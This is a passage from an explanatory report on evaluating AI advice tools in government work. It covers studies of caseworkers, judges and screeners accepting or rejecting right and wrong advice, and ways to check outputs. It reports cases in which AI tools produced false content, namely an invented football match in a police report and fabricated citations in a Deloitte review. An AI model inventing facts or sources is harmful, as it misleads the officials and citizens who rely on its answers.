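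Teams should also compare error rates between groups of people. In one of Boban's examples, a model misses 5 per cent of the people it should identify in one group and 9 per cent in another. If the test included 200 such people from each group, the gap could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 from each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A test large enough to give a reliable overall score may therefore be far too small to show that a tool treats groups equally.

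### Finding the relevant notes in child-welfare files

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* shows how a tool can do one part of a job much better than another. A Canadian child-welfare agency wanted to know why some families stayed involved with it for so long. Each family had a service plan listing activities, such as attending treatment, and caseworkers recorded what happened in notes. The researchers wanted to use a language model to find the notes that showed work on the planned activities. Because the notes were sensitive, they used Llama 3.1, a small model that can run on a local computer.

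The test covered 100 families, 25 from each of four bands of case length, and their 6,031 notes. The model summarised each note, then classified the summary as showing progress on an activity or not. One researcher labelled all the notes by hand and consulted two colleagues at the agency about unclear ones.

| Length of case | Agreement with human labels | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
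|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 38% | 13% |

The model found most of the relevant notes but often marked irrelevant ones as relevant too. Suppose a file from the third group has 60 notes, half of them relevant. At these rates the model would return about 40 notes, 14 of them irrelevant. The caseworker would have a third fewer notes to read but would miss four relevant ones. Agreement of 73 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because about 54 per cent would be expected by chance in that group.

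The researchers found the causes of the errors by reading them. If a plan mentioned a "safety plan", the model tended to accept any note about safety. Because the researchers had removed names to protect privacy, the model also accepted notes in which the wrong person carried out the activity. It missed notes that relied on local knowledge, such as the initials of a hospital. A glossary might fix that last problem, but prompting cannot restore the missing names.

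The researchers also asked the model which themes each note covered, such as health or custody. According to the model's labels, notes in the longest cases increasingly dealt with new problems that the service plan did not mention, and the researchers' own reading confirmed this. However, they only spot-checked the labels, so there is no accuracy figure. Before charting the themes, they had also separated relevant from irrelevant notes by hand, a task the model did badly. The charts therefore show what the model could do after a person had sorted the notes.

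A larger model might well do better, and the researchers were not trying to build a finished tool. But a department should look for a similar decline in performance on longer cases, because those were the files the agency most wanted help with.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Some of the child-welfare notes had no obvious reference answer. Under one plan, the agency was to help separated parents work with a mediator, but the caseworker ended up reluctantly mediating between them herself. The researchers' colleagues at the agency explained that managers might not count this as progress on the plan, since mediation was not her job, but that caseworkers often do such things to build trust with families. Nobody could therefore simply mark the model wrong if it classed this as progress.

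Yorke's data contain similar cases. In 2006 an MP asked the Prime Minister to support women facing violence from their partners, and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human coders labelled the question Law and Crime. Five set-ups gave the same label, and three gave Social Welfare, which is also reasonable.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that much disagreement between models and people is of this kind. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts for each, and gave the same instructions to 13 models, 165 online workers and themselves. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the people, and clearer instructions raised agreement among models and people alike.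 The researchers conclude that a human label should not automatically be treated as correct when a model's label differs.

That seems right for vague concepts in political texts, but less convincing for benefits decisions. Two caseworkers who agree may both have misread the regulations, and a tribunal can settle a point of law, whereas no equivalent authority can settle whether a speech is about security. Baumann and colleagues also found no link between how well human labellers agreed on a task and how often model labels led to wrong conclusions, so ambiguity cannot explain all of the models' errors. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. This would find many unclear cases but miss errors that the models share.

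A department can measure how much disputed answers affect its test by having two experts answer each case separately. Suppose the test has 100 cases and a pass mark of 85, and the tool matches the first expert on 82 cases and only the second on another 7. It fails with 82 if only the first expert's answers count, but passes with 89 if either expert's answer is accepted. The department should choose between these rules before the test. Policy staff should also settle the seven disputed cases and correct the guidance behind them, because caseworkers will face the same doubts with or without the tool.

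## Measuring what staff do with right and wrong advice

Once experts have settled the reference answers for testing a tool, a department can use the same cases to test the staff who will work with it. It needs this second test even if the tool scored well, because staff may reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Write *A* for the share of outputs that are right, *R* for the share of decisions that staff get right after right advice, and *W* for the share they get right after wrong advice. The accuracy of their decisions is then

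*A* × *R* + (1 − *A*) × *W*.

Testing the tool alone measures only how often its advice is right. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, and staff decide correctly in 75 per cent of cases after right advice and 20 per cent after wrong advice. Only 72 per cent of their decisions will be right. A chatbot that is right 85 per cent of the time would lead to better decisions (80 per cent right) if staff decided correctly in 88 per cent of cases after right advice and 35 per cent after wrong advice.

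*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, separates three questions: how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what happens when judges see it. A score could predict better than judges and still change nothing if they disregard it. Judges use information that the score leaves out, such as a defendant's remorse, and irrelevant things such as their own tiredness can affect them. Whether advice improves a decision depends partly on whether it displaces that information or those irrelevant influences.

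### Designing the test

For each case, the department prepares one right output and one wrong output. The wrong outputs should be mistakes the tool made in its own test, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. The department then randomly chooses which staff see advice and, for each of them, which cases come with right advice and which with wrong advice. Every case should be seen by some staff with right advice, some with wrong advice and some with none.

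Random assignment keeps other differences from distorting the result. If staff chose whether to use the chatbot, the keenest or the least confident might choose it. If the department only watched them use it, the chatbot would probably make most of its mistakes on hard cases, and the department could not tell whether the advice or the difficulty had caused staff errors. Ordinary use also produces too few mistakes to study. A chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time would give each person only about two wrong answers in 45.

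The unaided group shows how many staff would have given the same answer, right or wrong, without any advice.

The department should run this test on closed cases, because giving officials wrong advice on purpose in live cases could harm claimants. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that it would be unethical to run a field trial that showed child-welfare staff wrong risk scores.

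### Caseworkers who could not look up the answer

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran a test much like this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food assistance under SNAP but do not decide who receives it. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. Two experts in SNAP quality control had confirmed each correct answer.

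The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work unaided and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. They fixed the suggestions in advance so that each caseworker's chatbot was right on between 53 and 100 per cent of the questions.

| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| Low quality (right on 53–73%) | 26 | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93%) | 17 | 73% |
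| High quality (96–100%) | 51 | 76% |

Even the low-quality chatbots helped. The questions were hard because they reflected mistakes that SNAP agencies commonly make, and the worst chatbot was about as accurate as an unaided caseworker. But caseworkers with the best chatbots still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, although they would have made at most two mistakes if they had followed every suggestion. The gap of 3 percentage points between caseworkers with medium-quality and high-quality chatbots could easily be due to chance, because so few had a medium-quality one.

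For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a right and a wrong suggestion, so they could compare caseworkers' answers to the same questions with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. They classed questions as easy or hard by how well the unaided group had answered them. Putting their results into the formula gives the last column below, which shows how often a chatbot would have to be right before caseworkers did better with it than without it. This rate is (*U* − *W*) ÷ (*R* − *W*), where *U* is caseworkers' unaided accuracy.

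| Questions | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, a chatbot has to be right about four times in five to avoid making caseworkers less accurate. Almost any chatbot would help on hard questions, because unaided caseworkers did about as well as if they had guessed among four or five options. A department could therefore get most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm by offering the chatbot only on topics that its staff find difficult. These estimates assume that caseworkers respond to right and wrong suggestions in the same way however accurate the chatbot is overall.

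The figures for easy questions are uncertain because there were only four of them. Caseworkers' accuracy on these questions fell from 75 per cent unaided to 29.7 per cent when they saw a wrong suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues describe this fall as about two-thirds, but it is nearer 60 per cent, which is still a large effect. They suggest that caseworkers were not confident enough in their own knowledge to overrule the chatbot.

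Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They said they followed its suggestions about 70 per cent of the time, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. Those who thought more highly of their chatbot did score better, but probably because following any of the chatbots more often tended to raise scores.

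### Right advice that staff did not use

Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80 per cent of the time, and then levelled off. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. When the chatbot was right on every question, caseworkers answered 65 per cent of the hard ones correctly, compared with 22 per cent unaided, but they would have scored 100 per cent by accepting every suggestion.

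The researchers attribute this to staff not trusting the chatbot and not being able to tell good suggestions from bad. The second cause seems better supported. Staff who cannot tell which suggestions are wrong will reject some right ones whenever they try to be careful, however much they trust the chatbot. Telling them to trust it more would help only if it were nearly always right, and would otherwise do harm.

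Gosciak and colleagues think that, as chatbots improve, caseworkers ignoring right advice will be a much bigger problem than wrong advice. The numbers partly support this. If a chatbot were right 85 per cent of the time and caseworkers responded as they did on the 35 questions, they would answer 23 questions in 100 wrongly despite right advice, and 12 in 100 wrongly after wrong advice. But many caseworkers who ignored right advice would have been wrong without it too, so their clients were no worse off. Wrong advice on an easy question causes a mistake that the caseworker would probably not have made alone.

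Several features of the experiment limit how far its numbers apply to daily work. The researchers picked the most helpful right suggestion and the most plausible wrong one for each question, so the results probably exaggerate both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. Caseworkers also did not have to type a question and judge a rambling reply. A real chatbot built for caseworkers in Los Angeles got 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, but 76 per cent when it answered the same questions in its own words. The researchers also asked participants not to use Google or other tools, whereas a caseworker at her desk could open the policy manual.

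About 37 per cent of participants failed a question that checked whether they were paying attention. The main results were similar among those who passed, so carelessness does not explain them. The researchers kept everyone in the main analysis because caseworkers in real offices also have many demands on their attention. The chatbot did not save time. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

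### When other evidence contradicts the advice

The caseworkers in Los Angeles could check a wrong suggestion only against their own knowledge. In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people written evidence that contradicted the advice. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to end the contract of one of three teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score out of ten, which supposedly predicted performance with 95 per cent accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score was never the one with the worst written evaluation.

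Some participants, chosen at random, learned that an algorithm had produced the score, while the others learned that human consultants had. The table shows how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

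The differences among members of the public could be due to chance, while civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, but they tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the term. Still, only about one participant in ten followed the score at all, so there was little deference of either kind.

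It is less clear that the participants decided well. The scenario had no right answer, and if the score really was 95 per cent accurate, those who ignored it may have relied on it too little.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent dismissed her when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when she had the Dutch one. If names made no difference, a gap this large in the predicted direction would occur about 4 times in 100, or 8 times in 100 counting gaps in either direction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc registered their prediction in advance, so the 4-in-100 figure is defensible, but the evidence is not strong.

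The gap in dismissals between the two teachers was smaller when participants believed that an algorithm had produced the score: 11.6 per cent dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 10.6 per cent the Dutch one. When they believed that consultants had produced it, the figures were 12.9 and 6.2 per cent. The experiment was too small to show whether the two kinds of advice really have different effects.

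Civil servants, who took part just after the childcare benefits scandal, did the opposite, dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often than the Dutch one (5.0 against 8.3 per cent). The scandal may have influenced them, but they may also have wanted to look fair because their invitation came from a panel with links to the government.

Officials may also prefer advice that matches their professional judgement. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 Dutch police officers where they would go to intercept suspects fleeing a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two places. Earlier interviews with police had established which place officers would find sensible. For instance, officers expected suspects to head for the motorway after a cash machine robbery.

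On a scale from 1 to 7, officers' average trust in a recommendation was about 5.3 when it matched their own judgement and about 4.9 when it did not. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 28 per cent higher odds of following the recommendation. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers accept AI recommendations that match what they already thought, rather than following AI blindly. The researchers see this as useful if the AI is wrong, but as an obstacle if the AI is right and the officer is biased.

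Selten and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because they left the officers who saw no recommendation out of their analysis. An officer who headed for the motorway when the AI recommended it might have gone there anyway. The experiment also had no right answers, so following the AI could not be classed as good or bad reliance.

Adding an explanation to the recommendation did not detectably change officers' trust. A more recent experiment, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), tested written explanations, visual explanations and a combination of both with retired police officers and members of the public. The combination raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve decisions.

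### Wrong scores in real child-welfare cases

Child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received some wrong advice by accident. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scored each report from 1 to 20. It labelled the riskiest reports "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to leave one of those uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the model some wrong information, which made some scores too high or too low.

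De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. The screeners responded to the model. They investigated about 45 per cent of all reports both before and after the launch, but among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

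Screeners did not always follow the label. They investigated 66 per cent of the reports that carried it, and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They did better when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases scored too low and in 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the screeners had noticed real problems.

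The 57 per cent is not a rate of overreliance, because the call may have given screeners good reasons to investigate. A label counted as mistaken if it differed from the one the model should have given, but even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. Many of the errors were also small, so screeners often saw a roughly accurate score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also could not assign the errors at random, so reports with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. Nobody visited the families whose reports the screeners rejected. The study's advantage over the experiments is that the screeners knew a child's safety might depend on their decision.

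### A trial in which some outcomes stay hidden

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised advice in real cases without giving anyone false information. A judge there decides whether a newly arrested person can go free on a promise to return to court or must first deposit cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases and nothing from the tool in the rest. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), describes the study as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

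When the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved without it. Any department will face the same problem if its decisions affect what it can later observe. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that researchers can still use the trial to tell whether the tool reduced the judge's mistakes.

In an example with 1,000 arrested people in each group, *N* is the number in a group who would stay out of trouble without bail. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

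| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail and stayed out of trouble | 600 | 600 |
| Released without bail and got into trouble | 150 | 140 |
| Required to pay bail unnecessarily | *N* − 600 | *N* − 600 |
| Total mistakes | *N* − 450 | *N* − 460 |

Subtracting one total from the other cancels *N*, so the judge makes 10 fewer mistakes with the tool whatever the value of *N*. A department deciding whether to introduce a tool mainly needs this difference, although the method cannot give the judge's overall error rate.

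In the real trial there was no such improvement. Across 1,891 cases, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 69.9 per cent of the time when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when the judge had. The judge's error rate did not change. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the tool alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, largely by requiring bail from people who did not need it. The large language model they tried in 2024 would also have made worse decisions than the judge.

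The judge was therefore right not to follow the tool more closely. If the county had measured only agreement, it would have seen agreement rise by 5.6 percentage points and might have mistaken that for progress.

The trial randomised cases, so the same judge saw the tool's scores in some cases but not in others. What the judge learned from the scores could have influenced decisions in the cases without them, hiding some of the tool's effect. A department could avoid this by randomising officials instead, though it would need many more of them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly.

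### What an override rate can show

Departments rarely run trials, but their systems often record how many outputs staff override. A low override rate could mean that the tool is good and staff know it, or that staff approve whatever the tool produces. In each of the three imaginary offices below, staff handle 1,000 outputs and override 2 per cent of them.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Wrong outputs accepted |
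|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| East | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| South | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Staff in North accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Staff in East would do better if they accepted every answer. Staff in South accept every right answer, but also four-fifths of the wrong ones.

The override rate is more informative once the department knows from testing how often the tool is wrong. If the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and staff override only 2 per cent of its outputs, they must be accepting wrong outputs in at least 8 per cent of cases. But even if the two rates match, staff may still be overriding correct outputs and accepting wrong ones, like the earlier reviewer who rejected one answer in ten at random.

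Rules and workload also affect how often staff override a tool. In Allegheny County, a screener had to persuade a supervisor before setting aside a mandatory label, which would discourage some justified overrides. She could also reject a score she believed, for example because the county had recently investigated the same family. An override therefore doesn't always mean the official thought the tool was wrong, and an official may accept advice that didn't influence her. To interpret the override rate, a department could take random samples of accepted and overridden outputs and have experts decide the cases again without seeing the tool's output or the official's decision.

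### Whether people with AI do better than either alone

The hope behind decision support is that an official and a tool will catch each other's mistakes and so do better together than either would alone. Research has mostly not found this benefit. De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people with decision support often did no better than people without it. Gosciak and colleagues cite later work in which people working with AI tended to do worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

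Neither caseworkers using the more accurate chatbots nor the Dane County judge using the tool did better than whichever was more accurate alone, the person or the technology. Caseworkers with medium and high-quality chatbots did much better than unaided caseworkers, but worse than the chatbots alone. In Dane County, the judge was more accurate than the tool, and the judge with the tool did better than the tool alone but no better than the judge alone.

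The right comparison depends on what the department can choose. If the law requires an official to decide, the department should compare officials who have the tool with officials who do not. The chatbot was a clear success by that standard. Its own score shows how much further staff could improve by making better use of its correct answers, but does not establish whether the department should let it decide alone.

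Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found that judges often override the scores, with little evidence about when overriding them makes decisions better or worse. They did not search the literature exhaustively, and most of the studies come from the United States.

The scores in those studies were also not very accurate. One standard measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to someone who goes on to reoffend than to someone who does not. A coin toss would achieve 50 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values between 64 and 73 per cent for six pretrial tools. A judge has limited reason to defer to such a tool, so these studies are weak evidence of how officials would use a chatbot that answers 95 per cent of questions about the rules correctly.

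### Why the results differ

Wrong advice badly misled the caseworkers in Los Angeles. It misled the child-welfare screeners less, and it hardly misled the Dutch participants, if the score counts as wrong advice. The studies differed in what people could compare the advice with and in what counted as a right answer.

| Study | What people had besides the advice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues | The client's details and their own knowledge | Agreed by experts |
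| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | A written evaluation that contradicted the score | None |
| Selten and colleagues | A map and police experience | None |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call and the family's full records | The score the model should have shown |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | The judge's own view of the case | Visible only for people released without bail |

The other evidence available to staff probably matters most. Dutch participants could see the personnel officer's praise beside the low score. Screeners in Allegheny County could open the family's records, and the fault affected the information reaching the model but not what the screeners saw. The caseworkers had no comparable evidence. Because they could see no sign that a suggestion was wrong, most of those who accepted it showed overreliance, not automation bias.

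The kind of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, as when a pilot reads the instruments. Most research on people ignoring algorithms concerns predictions of what someone will do. Such predictions are bound to fail sometimes, and people may lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it fail. But the caseworkers both accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones on a single task with definite answers, so the kind of task cannot fully explain why people accept or reject advice.

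Expertise gives staff limited protection against wrong advice. Years of experience were only weakly related to the caseworkers' scores, and wrong advice lowered their scores most on the questions they knew best. The police officers held more firmly to their own judgement, which helps only if that judgement is sound. They may have done so because they were trained for the decision they were making, whereas only 4 per cent of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material.

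High stakes may make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might handle invented calls differently from real reports of abuse, and they cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. But people who are careful can still lack the information they need. The judge in Dane County was deciding about people's liberty and made as many mistakes with the tool as without it.

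Attitudes may also have changed since some of these studies. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran theirs in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and suggest that their participants were sceptical partly because they had little experience of algorithms that worked well. Pilots and doctors, who have shown automation bias in many studies, use reliable automation every day. If officials start to use reliable automation as routinely, they may defer to it more.

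The screeners had also learned to read the county's records before they had the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that one can assume the same behaviour from people who start the job later and have never had to decide without a score.

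## Checking individual outputs in daily work

The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County noticed some wrong scores because they could open the family's records. A caseworker who uses a chatbot needs a similar way to check each answer. She can do this if the answer links to the right paragraph of guidance and reading that paragraph takes less time than working out the claim herself. She must also know the rules well enough to notice when the paragraph doesn't cover the claimant, and have time to read it and permission to overrule the chatbot.

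A check can fail if any one of these is missing. The caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment had no source to consult. Robodebt staff sometimes had evidence that a debt was wrong, but had instructions to accept the system's calculation.

Some outputs take as much work to check as to produce. Williams lists a lawyer's options in such cases, most of which also suit an official. The official can work without the tool, or redo the whole task as a check, which saves no work. She can use the tool only for the parts she can check, for example to find the guidance before applying the rule herself. Or she can check what she can and accept the remaining risk, which may be reasonable for a reminder letter but is hard to defend when the output stops a payment.

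### Errors that the text does not show

Omissions are harder to catch than invented details, such as a home visit that never happened, because they give the reader nothing to look up. Williams reports that a New York judge identified the omission of binding decisions by the state's appeal courts as a major problem with AI-generated filings. A reader could confirm that every case cited in such a filing was genuine and still not know that the most important one was missing.

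Suppose a chatbot summarises a 60-page benefits file in 12 accurate sentences but leaves out the letter on page 41 in which the claimant asks for an interpreter. To find the omission, the caseworker has to list the facts that could affect the decision (household, savings, health, language), not just those in the summary, and look for each one in the file. A word search will find some of them, but it could miss a disability that a doctor describes without using the word "disability".

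The department can make this easier by having the tool fill in a form, with a passage from the file for each item or the words "not found". Caseworkers can then search the file for any missing item, whereas they might not notice that a summary had left it out. The form can't cover facts that nobody thought to list, so experienced staff should also read a random sample of files in full. Reading five files a day, at 45 minutes each, would take three and three-quarter hours. After 20 working days staff would have read 100 files. Even if they found no serious omissions in the summaries of those files, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

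### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI tool's explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published tests of explanations by whether the explanation allowed this. In all five tests where it did, people using the AI with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's recommendation and a confidence score also did better than both.

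Most of the explanations that failed listed the features that had influenced the model. For example, a fraud score might come with a note that irregular earnings and a recent change of address had raised it. This may help an analyst who wants to improve the model, but the official still doesn't know whether the claim is fraudulent. The pattern is neat enough to warrant some caution, and Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were published. The five tasks that allowed verification, which included trivia questions and mazes, also differ from tasks such as predicting reoffending in ways other than the explanation.

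Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly by varying how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the true exit of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

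In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong AI suggestions about as often with the highlighted route as without it. In the largest mazes, the route reduced this overreliance. Solving a large maze alone takes a long search, but a person can fairly quickly trace a highlighted route to see whether it hits a wall. When the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right"), checking took more effort and the explanation helped less. Overreliance also fell when participants earned more for correct answers.

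Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. This matches the earlier example of the caseworker who stopped checking because her targets rewarded speed. It also suggests that departments should ask for explanations that make answers easier to check. A highlighted sentence in the guidance does this, but three fluent paragraphs on why the answer is right may take longer to assess than the original question.

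A maze route is unusually easy to check, but even there a passed check proves more than a failed one. A clear route to an exit proves the suggestion right, while a route through a wall shows only that this particular route fails. Similarly, if the linked guidance doesn't support the chatbot's answer, the answer may still be true, and the caseworker now has to work out whether it is.

### Citations and answers of "I don't know"

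*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared explanations and source links as additions to AI answers. In the study, 308 US adults each answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. An AI gave them an answer to every question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of supporting detail, with links to three real web pages, or with both the paragraph and the links.

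| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though participants still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The questions were deliberately chosen because most people get them wrong, which probably made participants less likely to spot wrong answers.

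Which display is better depends on how accurate the AI is. If people reacted in the same way to a more accurate AI, showing sources alone would lead to more correct decisions only if the AI was right less than about 57 per cent of the time. If the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, people would get about 74 per cent of questions right with both and 69 per cent with sources alone. But with both, they would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, which matters more when one wrong decision does a lot of harm.

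Of the 308 participants, 189 did not open a single link to a source. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but opened none. The difference may partly reflect who chose to click. Even those who opened a source went along with the wrong answer more than half the time. Some participants also said that links made an answer more credible, which would be a problem if the links were irrelevant or invented.

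Participants accepted wrong answers 70 per cent of the time even when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent. One self-contradictory answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half.

Professionals may use citations more than online participants do. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI research assistant that answers questions from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. Each claim has a citation that opens the report at the relevant page with the passage highlighted. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used it over five months, including government staff, academics and charity employees. The researchers interviewed 20 users, of whom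 17 rated the citations 5 out of 5 for usefulness and the other three rated them 4.

The interviewees did not check every citation, but usually opened one when a claim was surprising, counterintuitive or numerical. This is a sensible way to save time, but it misses mistakes that sound plausible. None of the interviewees reported a mismatch between a claim and its source, which is encouraging, but they could not have noticed mismatches in citations they didn't open. Karnatak and colleagues did not measure how many errors users caught. Several interviewees also trusted the answers because they trusted the World Bank, but the Bank's reputation for reliable reports is little evidence that a language model has read them correctly.

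When its library doesn't contain enough evidence, AVA also declines to answer, gives a reason, and suggests another way to ask. Many interviewees took this as a sign of honesty. One called a refusal "half of the answer" because it showed him where research was missing. Others found the refusals unhelpful, and one said he would go to Google instead.

A chatbot that declines to answer some questions gives a smaller share of wrong answers but leaves more work for staff. Suppose it would get 10 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. It declines 15, of which it would have answered six wrongly and nine correctly. Four of the 85 answers it gives are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to just under 5. Staff then have to work out the other 15 cases themselves. If they type those questions into a general chatbot instead, the department may be no better off, and its records will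 understate the errors in its decisions.

### Unchecked output in official work

Two recent cases involved mistakes that someone could have found in minutes. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa. A West Midlands Police report to the group mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable at first told MPs that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying the mistake came from Microsoft Copilot.

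The police inspectorate found other faults in the force's evidence, so the invented match does not by itself explain the ban. It also found that the force had looked for material to support a ban it already favoured. People who check only what surprises them would be especially likely to miss an error that supports what they already believe.

In the other case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the automated system that penalises job seekers. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the review cited academic papers that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. An academic noticed the errors after publication. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that it had used generative AI, and the firm agreed to refund part of its fee. The department said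 the recommendations had not changed, but the false citations and quotation gave readers less reason to trust them.

These cases complicate the argument about the effort of checking. Looking up a fixture or a reference takes little time, but neither the police nor Deloitte did it in time to prevent the error. A department therefore has to assign a named person to open the sources, because a policy that tells everyone to verify their work is not enough. It also can't rely on a disclaimer to shift responsibility. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

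A compulsory sign-off can also become a formality. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a tool that helps researchers review academic literature and requires them to approve its drafts before it continues. In a survey after a short trial, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The answers show what participants expected to do, not what they did, but they suggest that more than a third would approve the tool's drafts without checking them.

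### Remedies and their effect on both rates

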